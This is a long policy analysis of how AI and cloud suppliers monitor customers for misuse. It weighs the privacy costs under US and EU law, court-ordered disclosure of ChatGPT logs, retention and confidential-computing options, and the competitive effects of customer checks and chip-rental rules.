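People lose privacy when a supplier's staff, a thief or an opponent in court reads what they typed. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The allegation is unproven. In another privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had consented, because its terms tell users that it may disclose their prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). A user's acceptance of those terms can't serve as consent from the other people the user writes about.

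Monitoring puts businesses' secrets at risk. A company's prompts may contain source code or legal advice, and its usage records alone can show when it began training a large model. In *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, Allison and Triolo (2024) explain that the 2024 US proposal on cloud customers would have collected the planned dates and computing power of foreign companies' large training runs, along with details of their cybersecurity. A group of French AI experts warned President Macron that the scheme threatened trade secrets.

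Governments can demand any data a supplier keeps. Foreign customers of American cloud providers have particular reason to worry, because they have no vote on how the US government uses its powers. Allison and Triolo compare the 2024 proposal to the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that helps US courts obtain data held on servers abroad and that caused a backlash in France.

Monitoring deters some lawful use because people think somebody is watching, and this harm is the hardest to measure. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in *Chilling Effects* (2016) that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US government in June 2013. Penney studied state surveillance, so the effect of a company's misuse checks could be smaller. But a teenager who wants to ask a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may be just as deterred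 by a company reviewer as by a government one.

### When does US law protect a prompt?

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main US law on when a cloud company may hand over what its customers store. A provider that serves the public may not disclose the content of customers' communications to anyone, whether government or private. There are exceptions for consent, for life-threatening emergencies and for protecting the provider's own service. It may, however, give billing and usage records to private parties, though it generally may not volunteer them to the government. The Cloud Security Act would relax that limit for certain foreign customers.

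The police can compel disclosure, but they need stronger grounds for more revealing records. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name and payment details, while detailed usage records require a court order based on specific facts. The statute still lets the police obtain some older content without a warrant, but prosecutors have generally sought one since an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution protects stored email.

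Congress wrote the Act for email and remote storage, and how far it covers chatbots is unsettled. An email provider carries messages between other people, but OpenAI is arguably the recipient of a question typed into ChatGPT, and a recipient may consent to disclosure. The Act protects material sent for storage or processing only if the provider has no right to access it for other purposes. Terms that let a supplier train on customers' prompts may therefore weaken the prompts' legal protection.

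OpenAI relied partly on the Act when it asked a court to seal the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). The judge ordered their release instead (CP24, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Faisal reports that she found no compelling reason for secrecy but allowed narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The public interest in these chats is unusually strong, so the ruling doesn't mean courts will release ordinary users' conversations.

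The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, used to give little protection to records held by companies. In 1970s cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court developed the third-party doctrine, under which people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to a business. Taken literally, the doctrine would leave every prompt without Fourth Amendment protection.

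The U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine considerably in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a robbery had used a warrant to make Google produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of a credit union. The justices held by six votes to three that obtaining this data was a search, even though Google held it (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). They compared the data to emails and documents that a user reasonably regards as private even when they are on Google's servers. Prompts resemble those documents, so the same reasoning probably protects them, but the Court did not decide whether it does.

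The Court also left open how broad a warrant can be. It sent the case back for a ruling on whether this warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). An AI supplier could face a similar demand covering everyone who asked about a particular poison in a given week. The privacy scholar Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, calls *Chatrie* the most important Fourth Amendment case of the century but does not think warrants protect people enough from digital surveillance.

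The Fourth Amendment restrains governments, so it does not stop a supplier from reading prompts on its own initiative. But if a law forced suppliers to search every conversation for evidence of crime, a court might treat them as agents of the state and require warrants. Compulsory monitoring is therefore more open to constitutional challenge than voluntary monitoring.

### What changes under European law?

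The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers a supplier's own monitoring. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When a hospital sends patients' notes to a hosted model, the hospital is the controller and the supplier is normally its processor. If the supplier uses the notes for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. Scanning the notes for misuse may count as such a purpose, depending on the contract.

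Consent is a poor legal ground because the hospital's staff can't consent on behalf of the patients. Legal obligation applies only if a law requires the scan. Most suppliers would have to rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to have a genuine aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. A classifier that blocks malware and then discards the text should pass this test, but storing every conversation for years in case one matters later probably would not.

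Stricter rules apply to information about health, political opinions and criminal offences. A private company may process data on offences only where EU or national law authorises it, so sharing a list of suspected misusers would be legally risky for AI companies in Europe.

Personal data may leave the EU only if it remains adequately protected. The EU's highest court struck down two arrangements for sending data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A replacement from 2023 survived a challenge in a lower EU court in September 2025, and the challenger appealed. A supplier that lets reviewers in California read flagged European prompts relies on that replacement or on standard contract terms. Keeping the servers in Ireland doesn't fully solve the problem, because the US CLOUD Act also covers data that American companies control abroad.

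### How copyright lawyers got 20 million chats

People whom neither the supplier nor the user expected can end up reading stored records. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training models on its articles, and it wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the model reproduced them. The judge handling the evidence at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but on 13 May 2025 an order in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it.

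According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid consumer accounts and ordinary API customers. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with a zero-retention agreement, so large businesses kept a protection that individuals lost. TechRepublic's *OpenAI and NYT Clash Over Millions of Private ChatGPT Conversations* points out that employees who had used personal accounts for work may have put their employers' information under the order without realising it.

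OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, according to the terms TechRound quotes.

The plaintiffs also wanted to read conversations, including ones that users had never tried to delete. They asked for 120 million and later accepted a sample of 20 million. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) describes the sample as a random selection of consumer chats from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI then offered to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million.

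District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the court relied on three safeguards: the sample was a tiny fraction of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order restricted the use of the evidence. Stein also noted that users had given OpenAI their data voluntarily. This resembles the reasoning behind the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court narrowed for government searches five months later.

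The sample's new readers were the publishers' outside lawyers and technical consultants. Someone's town, job and account of their divorce can identify them without a name, so a Times spokesperson went too far in saying that "no ChatGPT user's privacy is at risk" because OpenAI itself had anonymised the chats (Fox News' *OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). But removing more details makes the evidence less useful. The plaintiffs later complained that OpenAI had redacted the sample so heavily that it was unusable, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026).

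In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, dating from before the company installed a filter against reproducing protected text (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence (ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026)). They say an OpenAI engineer's testimony showed that the company had already assembled about 78 million anonymised chats for its own use, as Сизов reports. If so, OpenAI's earlier warnings about the burden of preparing logs for the court are much less convincing.

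OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim copies in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is about one in every 830,000 chats. The search was useful because a low rate of copying helps OpenAI's defence, but almost everyone whose chats were in the sample had nothing to do with the dispute. The court had not decided by November whether the training was lawful (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

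Chat histories also appear in court cases about the users themselves. *ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post identified at least 12 such cases in two years. The true number is probably higher, because many court files are hard to search.

### Thirty days, or nothing at all

Deleting records sooner is the simplest protection against unexpected readers. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said of OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data." The table compares several services, using rules from late 2026 for Amazon's Bedrock and from 2025 for the others.

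| Service | How long the supplier keeps prompts and answers |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT for consumers | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API | Normally up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API with zero retention | Not stored |
| Claude for consumers | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise up to 30 days after deletion, or two years if flagged |
| Claude Fable 5.2 on Bedrock | Up to 30 days, unless the customer has an exemption |
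| OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock | Up to 30 days, but only if flagged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock | Not stored |

Legal duties can extend any of the storage periods, as the preservation order did. Zero retention protects users better from such orders, because OpenAI can't hand over prompts it never stored. But suppliers mostly offer it to approved business customers, so a person discussing their own illness on a free account usually can't get it.

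A supplier can still do some monitoring under zero retention. It can block requests as they arrive, check account details, billing records and request times, and keep a classifier's score without the text. Those records might have exposed the accounts that shared payment methods in the distillation campaigns. But a customer who appealed a ban would have no stored conversation to cite.

Suppliers can compromise by storing only flagged conversations. If a supplier handles ten million conversations a day, keeping all of them for 30 days leaves 300 million that a thief could steal or a court could demand. Keeping only the 0.1% that a classifier flags would reduce that to 300,000, although most would be innocent people's conversations because false alarms are common. The supplier would also miss slow patterns made up of ordinary questions, such as the police analyst's. Anthropic's 30-day rule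 for its strongest models favours detection over privacy, a choice that is easier to defend for models that can help with serious attacks than for everyday ones.

### Ways to monitor less

Short retention works best with other measures, which reduce different privacy costs and miss different kinds of misuse.

| Measure | What it protects | What the supplier may miss |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold below which nobody has to prove their identity | Small customers | Harm that needs little compute |
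| Checking usage records before content | Prompts, files and business secrets | The purpose of the work |
| Automatic screening before human review | Conversations that no classifier flags | Misuse that looks ordinary |
| Summaries of many users at once | Individuals | A lone misuser |
| Warrants for government access | Customers, from speculative searches | Little, if emergencies are exempt |
| Independent audits | Everyone, from a supplier that breaks its own rules | Nothing, but audits cost money |

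Providers can limit the loss of privacy by checking less intrusive records first. A cloud company that suspects undeclared training can start with billing records and workload classification. Microsoft's reviewers investigated Unit 8200 without opening its files.

Automatic screening intrudes less than a stranger reading every conversation, but it still affects privacy. Software that scans for bomb-making instructions today can scan for criticism of a minister after an update, and users would see no difference. An auditor could check what the software looks for, how many conversations staff opened and why, and whether deleted records are gone. The auditor could do most of this from access logs, without reading the conversations.

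A warrant requirement protects people only from governments. It would not have kept the 20 million chats from the Times's lawyers, and it does not stop a supplier from looking at customers' data out of curiosity.

### Computing on data that the operator can't read

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on its way across a network. A processor normally has to decrypt the data to work on it, however, and at that point whoever controls the machine can read it. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with special hardware:

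1. The chip sets aside a protected area whose memory it encrypts with a key that the operator's software can't obtain.
2. It calculates a digital fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it, a step called attestation.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and fingerprint, and sends its data only if they match software the customer trusts.
4. The chip decrypts the data inside the protected area, processes it and encrypts the answer before it leaves.

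NVIDIA's H100 supports confidential computing, and Apple has used a related design since 2024 for AI requests that its phones send to its servers. The customer still has to trust the chip maker. In 2025 researchers defeated several such systems with cheap equipment connected to a server's memory, so an operator with physical access to the machine is still a risk.

Confidential computing hides little of the data that a company renting out raw servers should be using. The company can still bill for the machines and measure their power use, though it may lose some of the detailed chip readings that help classify workloads. Confidential computing interferes more with misuse detection on a hosted model, because the supplier's classifiers and investigators need the text of users' exchanges with the model.

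One solution is to run the classifier inside the protected area, where it could block a dangerous request and send out only a category and a score. Attestation would give customers a verified fingerprint of the running software, but they can't tell from the fingerprint what the software does unless they have seen the code. If the supplier publishes the code, attackers can practise against the classifier, and Rahman and Tajdari's experiments showed how much a private copy helps them evade it. An independent auditor could instead inspect the code in confidence and vouch for the fingerprint.

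Human review is harder to reconcile with this design. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it planned to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that even OpenAI could not read them, while automated systems would pass serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, to a small team of reviewers. These promises can't both be absolute, because any conversation that software can release to a reviewer is readable by someone other than the user. The privacy of every other conversation then depends on how narrowly the software defines a serious case. The design would still be a large improvement on a database that hundreds of employees or contractors can search.

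### What critics and supporters disagree about

Civil-liberties critics argue that systems built for one kind of surveillance rarely stay limited to it. The chat-log dispute supports their argument, since courts have ordered OpenAI to give copyright lawyers about 108 million conversations it had stored for other reasons. Critics raised the same objection to Apple's 2021 plan to scan iPhone photos for images of child abuse before they reached its cloud. They said governments would demand that Apple look for other things, which helped persuade the company to drop the plan the following year.

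Identity checks raise a related objection, since checking foreign customers means collecting information from everyone. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024) made this point about the checks that Commerce proposed, which the trade group's members would have had to pay for. It also cited a presidential advisory committee that thought such checks were unlikely to reduce foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure.

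Supporters reply that unmonitored misuse also has privacy victims, such as the phone users in the Mali and Unit 8200 cases, few of whom had any say over the supplier's privacy settings. Supporters also say their schemes are narrow. Allison and Triolo note that officials could defend the 2024 proposal by saying it would initially apply to only a handful of foreign companies able to train the most advanced models. That was a fair description of the proposal's reports on training runs, but its identity checks applied to purchases of any size.

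The two sides could probably agree on monitoring very large clusters, because it affects few customers, mostly companies, and a provider can ask them what they are doing without reading any of their data. They could also agree on classifiers that block narrowly defined dangers in a hosted model, if the supplier stores little data and an outsider can check what the supplier does.

They are unlikely to agree on a legal duty to search all conversations for possible crimes, or on identity checks for every small account. Better technology would reduce the number of people who read the data, but it wouldn't settle whether everyone should be searched to find a few offenders. Supporters of either measure should have to show that it catches enough serious misuse, and the published evidence so far is too thin to show that.

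In the police case, if the contractor's tool checked for a warrant and logged searches, it would protect the journalists with less intrusion than monitoring by any supplier further up the supply chain. The force's outside watchdog could inspect the log, and AWS or Anthropic could have an auditor confirm that the log exists, without either company reading a prompt.

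## How does monitoring affect competition?

Logs and audits cost money, and a contractor with thirty employees has far fewer customers to spread that cost over than a company like Palantir. Monitoring can thus affect which suppliers stay in business and which customers they serve. It can also show a large supplier what its rivals are doing, or give it a pretext for refusing to sell to them. If the checks are too burdensome, customers may look for suppliers in other countries.

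### What a check costs at two sizes of provider

The most detailed cost figures come from the dispute over the US Commerce Department's proposed checks on cloud customers, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that each provider would check 100 to 1,000 new accounts a year. It allowed 330 hours a year for the whole programme. A thousand checks would take 333 hours, so the estimate apparently left no time for building the system.

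The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, which opposed the rule, cited one member's estimate that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up the checks, because most sign-up pages collect only what the provider needs for billing.

The table combines the two estimates, on the assumption that a provider spreads its set-up cost over five years and that a provider with a thousand times as many new accounts pays ten times as much for its system.

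| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts a year | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Set-up cost | $1 million | $10 million |
| Set-up cost per new account | $200 | $2 |
| Cost of the check itself | $39 | $39 |
| Total per new account | $239 | $41 |

The small provider pays almost six times as much per customer. The effect depends on what the customer buys. Someone who rents a web server for $10 a month brings in $120 a year, so the check would use up about two years of revenue. A customer who rents eight H100s at $2 an hour each brings in about $140,000 a year, so the cost would be negligible. Checks on every account would therefore hurt small web hosts much more than small AI clouds.

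The coalition thinks $39 is far too low. It cites a 2022 survey by Fenergo, which sells software for customer reviews, in which banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each review. A bank's corporate clients are probably harder to check than most cloud customers. Even if each check did cost $500, the small provider would pay $700 per account and the large one $502, so the total cost would be much higher but would fall more evenly.

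The newsletter Interconnected predicted in 2023 that customer checks would make the big cloud companies bigger. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already have the compliance staff, because banks are among their most demanding customers. The newsletter also noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea of checks. But it argued that making cloud companies responsible for them would spare AI start-ups work that few could handle. Both effects are plausible, so the same rule could weaken small cloud companies while helping the small AI developers that rent from them.

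### When the cloud company is also a rival

Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also sell their own AI products. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a January 2025 study by the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The FTC staff found that the partnerships can give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others may not be able to get. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*, this includes data about models, development methods, confidential chip designs, and customer and revenue numbers. A cloud company could use this information to build products that compete with its partner's. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*,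 the staff gave voice assistants as an example of this overlap between partners' products. Amazon sells Alexa, and the companies whose models could replace Alexa were reportedly already powering it or would soon do so.

The study established that cloud companies have access to this information, but not that any of them misused it. The staff said explicitly that they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. The study's influence is also doubtful because the FTC commissioned it under President Biden, and Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) called its significance under President Trump uncertain.

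The partners gave up much of this information under investment deals they had negotiated. Monitoring could give a cloud company some of the same information about customers that never agreed to such a deal. A provider looking for an undeclared military project would track the size of a developer's cluster and use a workload classifier to identify what it runs. If the cluster grows from 5,000 chips to 20,000 and the classifier identifies the work as training, the provider also learns, months in advance, that a competing model is probably coming.

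A provider's promise not to use customers' data to compete with them may be inadequate. In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon employees had used data about independent sellers to develop Amazon's own-brand products, although company policy forbade it. Amazon later made a binding commitment to the European Commission not to use sellers' private data in this way.

Customers who distrust their cloud company can't easily leave. According to Squire Patton Boggs, all the partnerships in the FTC study included commitments to spend billions of dollars on cloud services, and moving between specialised services and chips can take a long time. Britain's competition authority found similar barriers to switching in the wider cloud market in July 2025, and recommended a closer investigation of Amazon and Microsoft.

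### Refusing to sell to a competitor

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the access that Windsurf, a popular AI programming assistant, had to Claude. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, complained that it got less than five days' notice, according to DevX's *Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude*. Five days is very little time to find another supplier, and users choose Windsurf partly for the models it offers.

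Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said the company cut Windsurf's access to Claude mainly because of reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf. *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (The Decoder, 2025) quotes him as saying that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Anthropic didn't claim that Windsurf was dangerous. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored Windsurf's access, which fits Kaplan's explanation.

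Wired reported a related case that August, when Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had used its programming tools in breach of its terms. It promised that OpenAI could still use Claude for benchmarks and safety tests. This exception is sensible because rivals are among those best able to find a model's faults.

The two cases show that a supplier will cut off a business customer at short notice for commercial reasons, and that its contracts let it do so. Neither is evidence that a supplier invented a safety concern to hurt a competitor. But if Anthropic had told Windsurf that its traffic looked suspicious, Windsurf would have had no good way to check.

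Bans on training rival models are harder to judge, because the commercial and safety reasons overlap. A developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has an interest in stopping others from copying its abilities through distillation. Anthropic also argues that copied models may lack the original's safeguards. But its standard terms in 2025 prohibited using Claude to build a "competing" product or train a competing model. This wording suggests that the ban exists mainly to protect Anthropic's business, because a ban concerned mainly with missing safeguards would also apply to a hospital that trained a small model on Claude's answers for its own use.

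The wording could also apply to a customer that hasn't changed its business. If Anthropic launched its own search tool for police forces, the contractor in the police case would become a competitor, and its supplier might be able to read the prompts that show which features its clients use most.

Competition law offers rejected customers limited help. American companies may generally choose their customers. A monopolist can break the law by ending a profitable relationship to weaken a rival, but courts seldom find that this has happened. EU law also restricts refusals to sell mainly when the seller is dominant. Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, has more reason to worry about these rules than Anthropic, which had strong competitors in 2025.

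### What happened to clouds with Chinese customers

Nvidia reportedly began limiting its customers' Chinese business before the US government did. On 3 November 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. The demand applied only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff reportedly made it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide".

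Sixteen days later, the new US rule on rented chips took effect. By 26 November, some sellers of Nvidia chips had gone much further than Nvidia or the government, telling cloud companies they would supply no chips if any of the computing power went to Chinese companies. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, attributes this to a CNBC report that cited two people familiar with the matter.

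The three limits affect small and large clouds very differently:

- A cloud with 10,000 B200 chips could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and stay within Nvidia's limit. But that is about 176 million TPP, nearly 15 times the amount at which the US rule requires a licence.
- A cloud with 300 of the same chips could rent 160 to Chinese companies without reaching the US threshold, because they come to less than six million TPP. But it would exceed Nvidia's limit.
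- Under the sellers' condition, neither cloud could rent a Chinese company a single chip.

A percentage is a poor substitute for a threshold based on computing power. It puts the most pressure on small clouds that specialise in Chinese customers, whether or not any of those customers could train an advanced model.

The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business "delayed or cancelled" since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). This is a large sum for about two weeks, but it combines cancelled projects, which may never return, with delayed ones that may lose little by waiting two months for a licence.

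Bank lending appears to have slowed but not stopped. *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that four loans worth $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, with no reported cancellations. Some of these projects may also be in SemiAnalysis's total, so the two figures can't be added. Lenders increasingly want proof of a US export licence before releasing money for chips, according to *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres* (The News International, 2026). This adds another fixed cost for local operators, whose American competitors can already avoid the rule's country licences.

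Other renters, such as start-ups in Texas or Jakarta, may now find it cheaper to train a model, at least until the market adjusts. Thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for sale, Asian data centres are looking for American customers, and Stan reports that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month.

### Will customers go to foreign suppliers?

So far, suppliers have turned Chinese customers away more than customers have left. Where those customers go next depends on who can offer them enough good chips. In October 2023, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins counted the locations where six big American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips. Their paper, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, lists 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Eight of the American locations offered the H100, then the best chip for training, but none of the Chinese ones did. A customer that left an American cloud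 for Alibaba or Huawei at that time had to accept older hardware. The count is three years old and covers locations rather than chips.

China has since tried to make its own chips more attractive to its data centres. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories may now train their models at home and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI. If they do, the US rule would have permanently moved some of their spending to Chinese suppliers, which Nvidia says it fears.

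Buyers can also avoid monitoring by smuggling chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for SemiAnalysis, argues that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is roughly a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling. Part of the evidence is trade statistics, which often disagree for innocent reasons, such as one country recording where goods were made and the other where they were sent. But the paper also cites prices of around $400,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs.

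Chinese companies might even move their computing to the United States, since Nanos and colleagues point out that they can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad. If many did, the rule would help American landlords at the expense of Malaysian ones, without much reducing the computing power available to Chinese developers, though American officials would find those data centres easier to inspect.

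The bigger commercial risk is that customers with no connection to China will leave because they dislike American checks or fear suddenly losing access. Industry groups have predicted this since the 2024 proposal, but a few weeks of data since the November rule aren't enough to confirm it.

### When may rivals share information about abusers?

A chip seller can decide on its own not to supply cloud providers that have Chinese customers. If sellers agreed with each other to do this, they could be breaking antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. AI companies that share information about abusers run a similar risk, since sharing a list of abusers can lead to a joint boycott of the people on it.

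Two old US Supreme Court cases show roughly when competitors may share information about their suppliers or customers. In 1914 the Court ruled against lumber retailers who circulated the names of wholesalers that sold directly to the public. The retailers had not promised one another to boycott the wholesalers, but the Court held that the list was meant to cause a boycott. In 1925 the Court allowed cement makers to share information about builders who took more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The cement makers were protecting themselves against fraud, and each remained free to decide how to respond.

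Most sharing about AI misuse resembles the cement case. If OpenAI tells Anthropic that certain email addresses and stolen API keys belong to a fraud ring, Anthropic can check its own accounts and make its own decision. The US antitrust authorities said in 2014 that exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to raise concerns, because they differ from exchanges about prices or business plans. Companies face more antitrust risk when they share customer lists and sales forecasts, or agree to ban the same customer.

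Distillation falls between the two cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google share information about distillation attempts, and the companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude compete with all three. Evidence of false identities and shared payment cards closely resembles the cement makers' evidence of fraud. An agreement never to sell to any Chinese developer, including honest ones, would look more like the lumber retailers' list, unless the law already required the refusal.

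### Protecting the careful supplier

Supporters of mandatory checks can argue, with good reason, that voluntary checks put careful firms at a disadvantage. Suppose a data centre turns away a suspicious customer who wants 1,000 H100s. At $2 an hour for each chip, it gives up about $17.5 million a year in revenue, which a competitor that doesn't check its customers can collect instead. The careful firm may then have to charge its other customers more. This lost revenue is much larger than the cost of checking identities, even if the system for doing so costs $1 million.

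A monitoring rule that binds all competing suppliers removes the advantage one could gain by monitoring less, provided that somebody enforces it. Without enforcement, the rule could make things worse, because honest suppliers would bear the cost of compliance and still lose customers to dishonest ones. This argument supports applying the same rule to every supplier, but it doesn't show that the rule should cover every small account, because a supplier gains little over its rivals by not vetting a customer who rents a $10 server.

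### Which remedies would work?

A shared verification service would reduce small providers' disadvantage the most. If 50 of them jointly paid $5 million for one system, each would pay $100,000. In the earlier example, that is $20 per new account over five years, which would lower the total cost of a check from $239 to $59. The service could also add up a customer's chips across several clouds and alert the providers only if the total exceeded a legal limit, so competitors would not have to reveal their sales to one another. A reseller could have its customers checked without revealing them to the cloud company that supplies it.

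Such a service would need a good appeals process, because one mistake could shut a customer out of every participating cloud. The service may also be hard to sustain. Six large Nordic banks founded a joint company for customer checks in 2019 and later closed it.

Internal separation would let a cloud company's safety staff see usage data while keeping it from the teams that build competing products. The EU's Digital Markets Act already forbids the large platforms it designates from using business users' private data to compete with them. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether to designate AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the Act. Amazon's experience with sellers' data suggests that a cloud company should log who opens usage data and let an outsider inspect the logs. But some information will always spread, because the people who order chips have to know that a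 large customer wants 20,000 more, and the chief executive usually oversees both the cloud business and the company's AI products.

Published criteria would help most with refusals of service. A supplier could list its grounds for cutting off a customer, state whether competing with it is one of them, and promise 30 days' notice except in an emergency. Under such a policy, Windsurf would still have lost access to Claude, but it would have had a month to prepare. The supplier should still keep the details of its classifiers secret.

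Thresholds are cheap and protect both small customers and their suppliers. A cloud provider that had to investigate only ten very large customers a year could do the work by hand. Even at $4,500 each, the highest figure in the bank survey, this would cost $45,000, compared with $239,000 for checking a thousand accounts. Exempting small providers rather than small customers would be a mistake, because evaders would know which providers to use.

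However, the November rule revealed a weakness in thresholds. A Chinese company may legally rent a few dozen chips from a foreign data centre without this licence, but some sellers now refuse to supply any cloud that would rent to it. Sellers gain little from such a small customer and could lose their supply of chips if they misjudge a larger one. The US government could publish a simple procedure for counting a customer's chips and promise not to punish firms that follow it in good faith. This would give sellers less reason to refuse customers the rule was not meant to cover.
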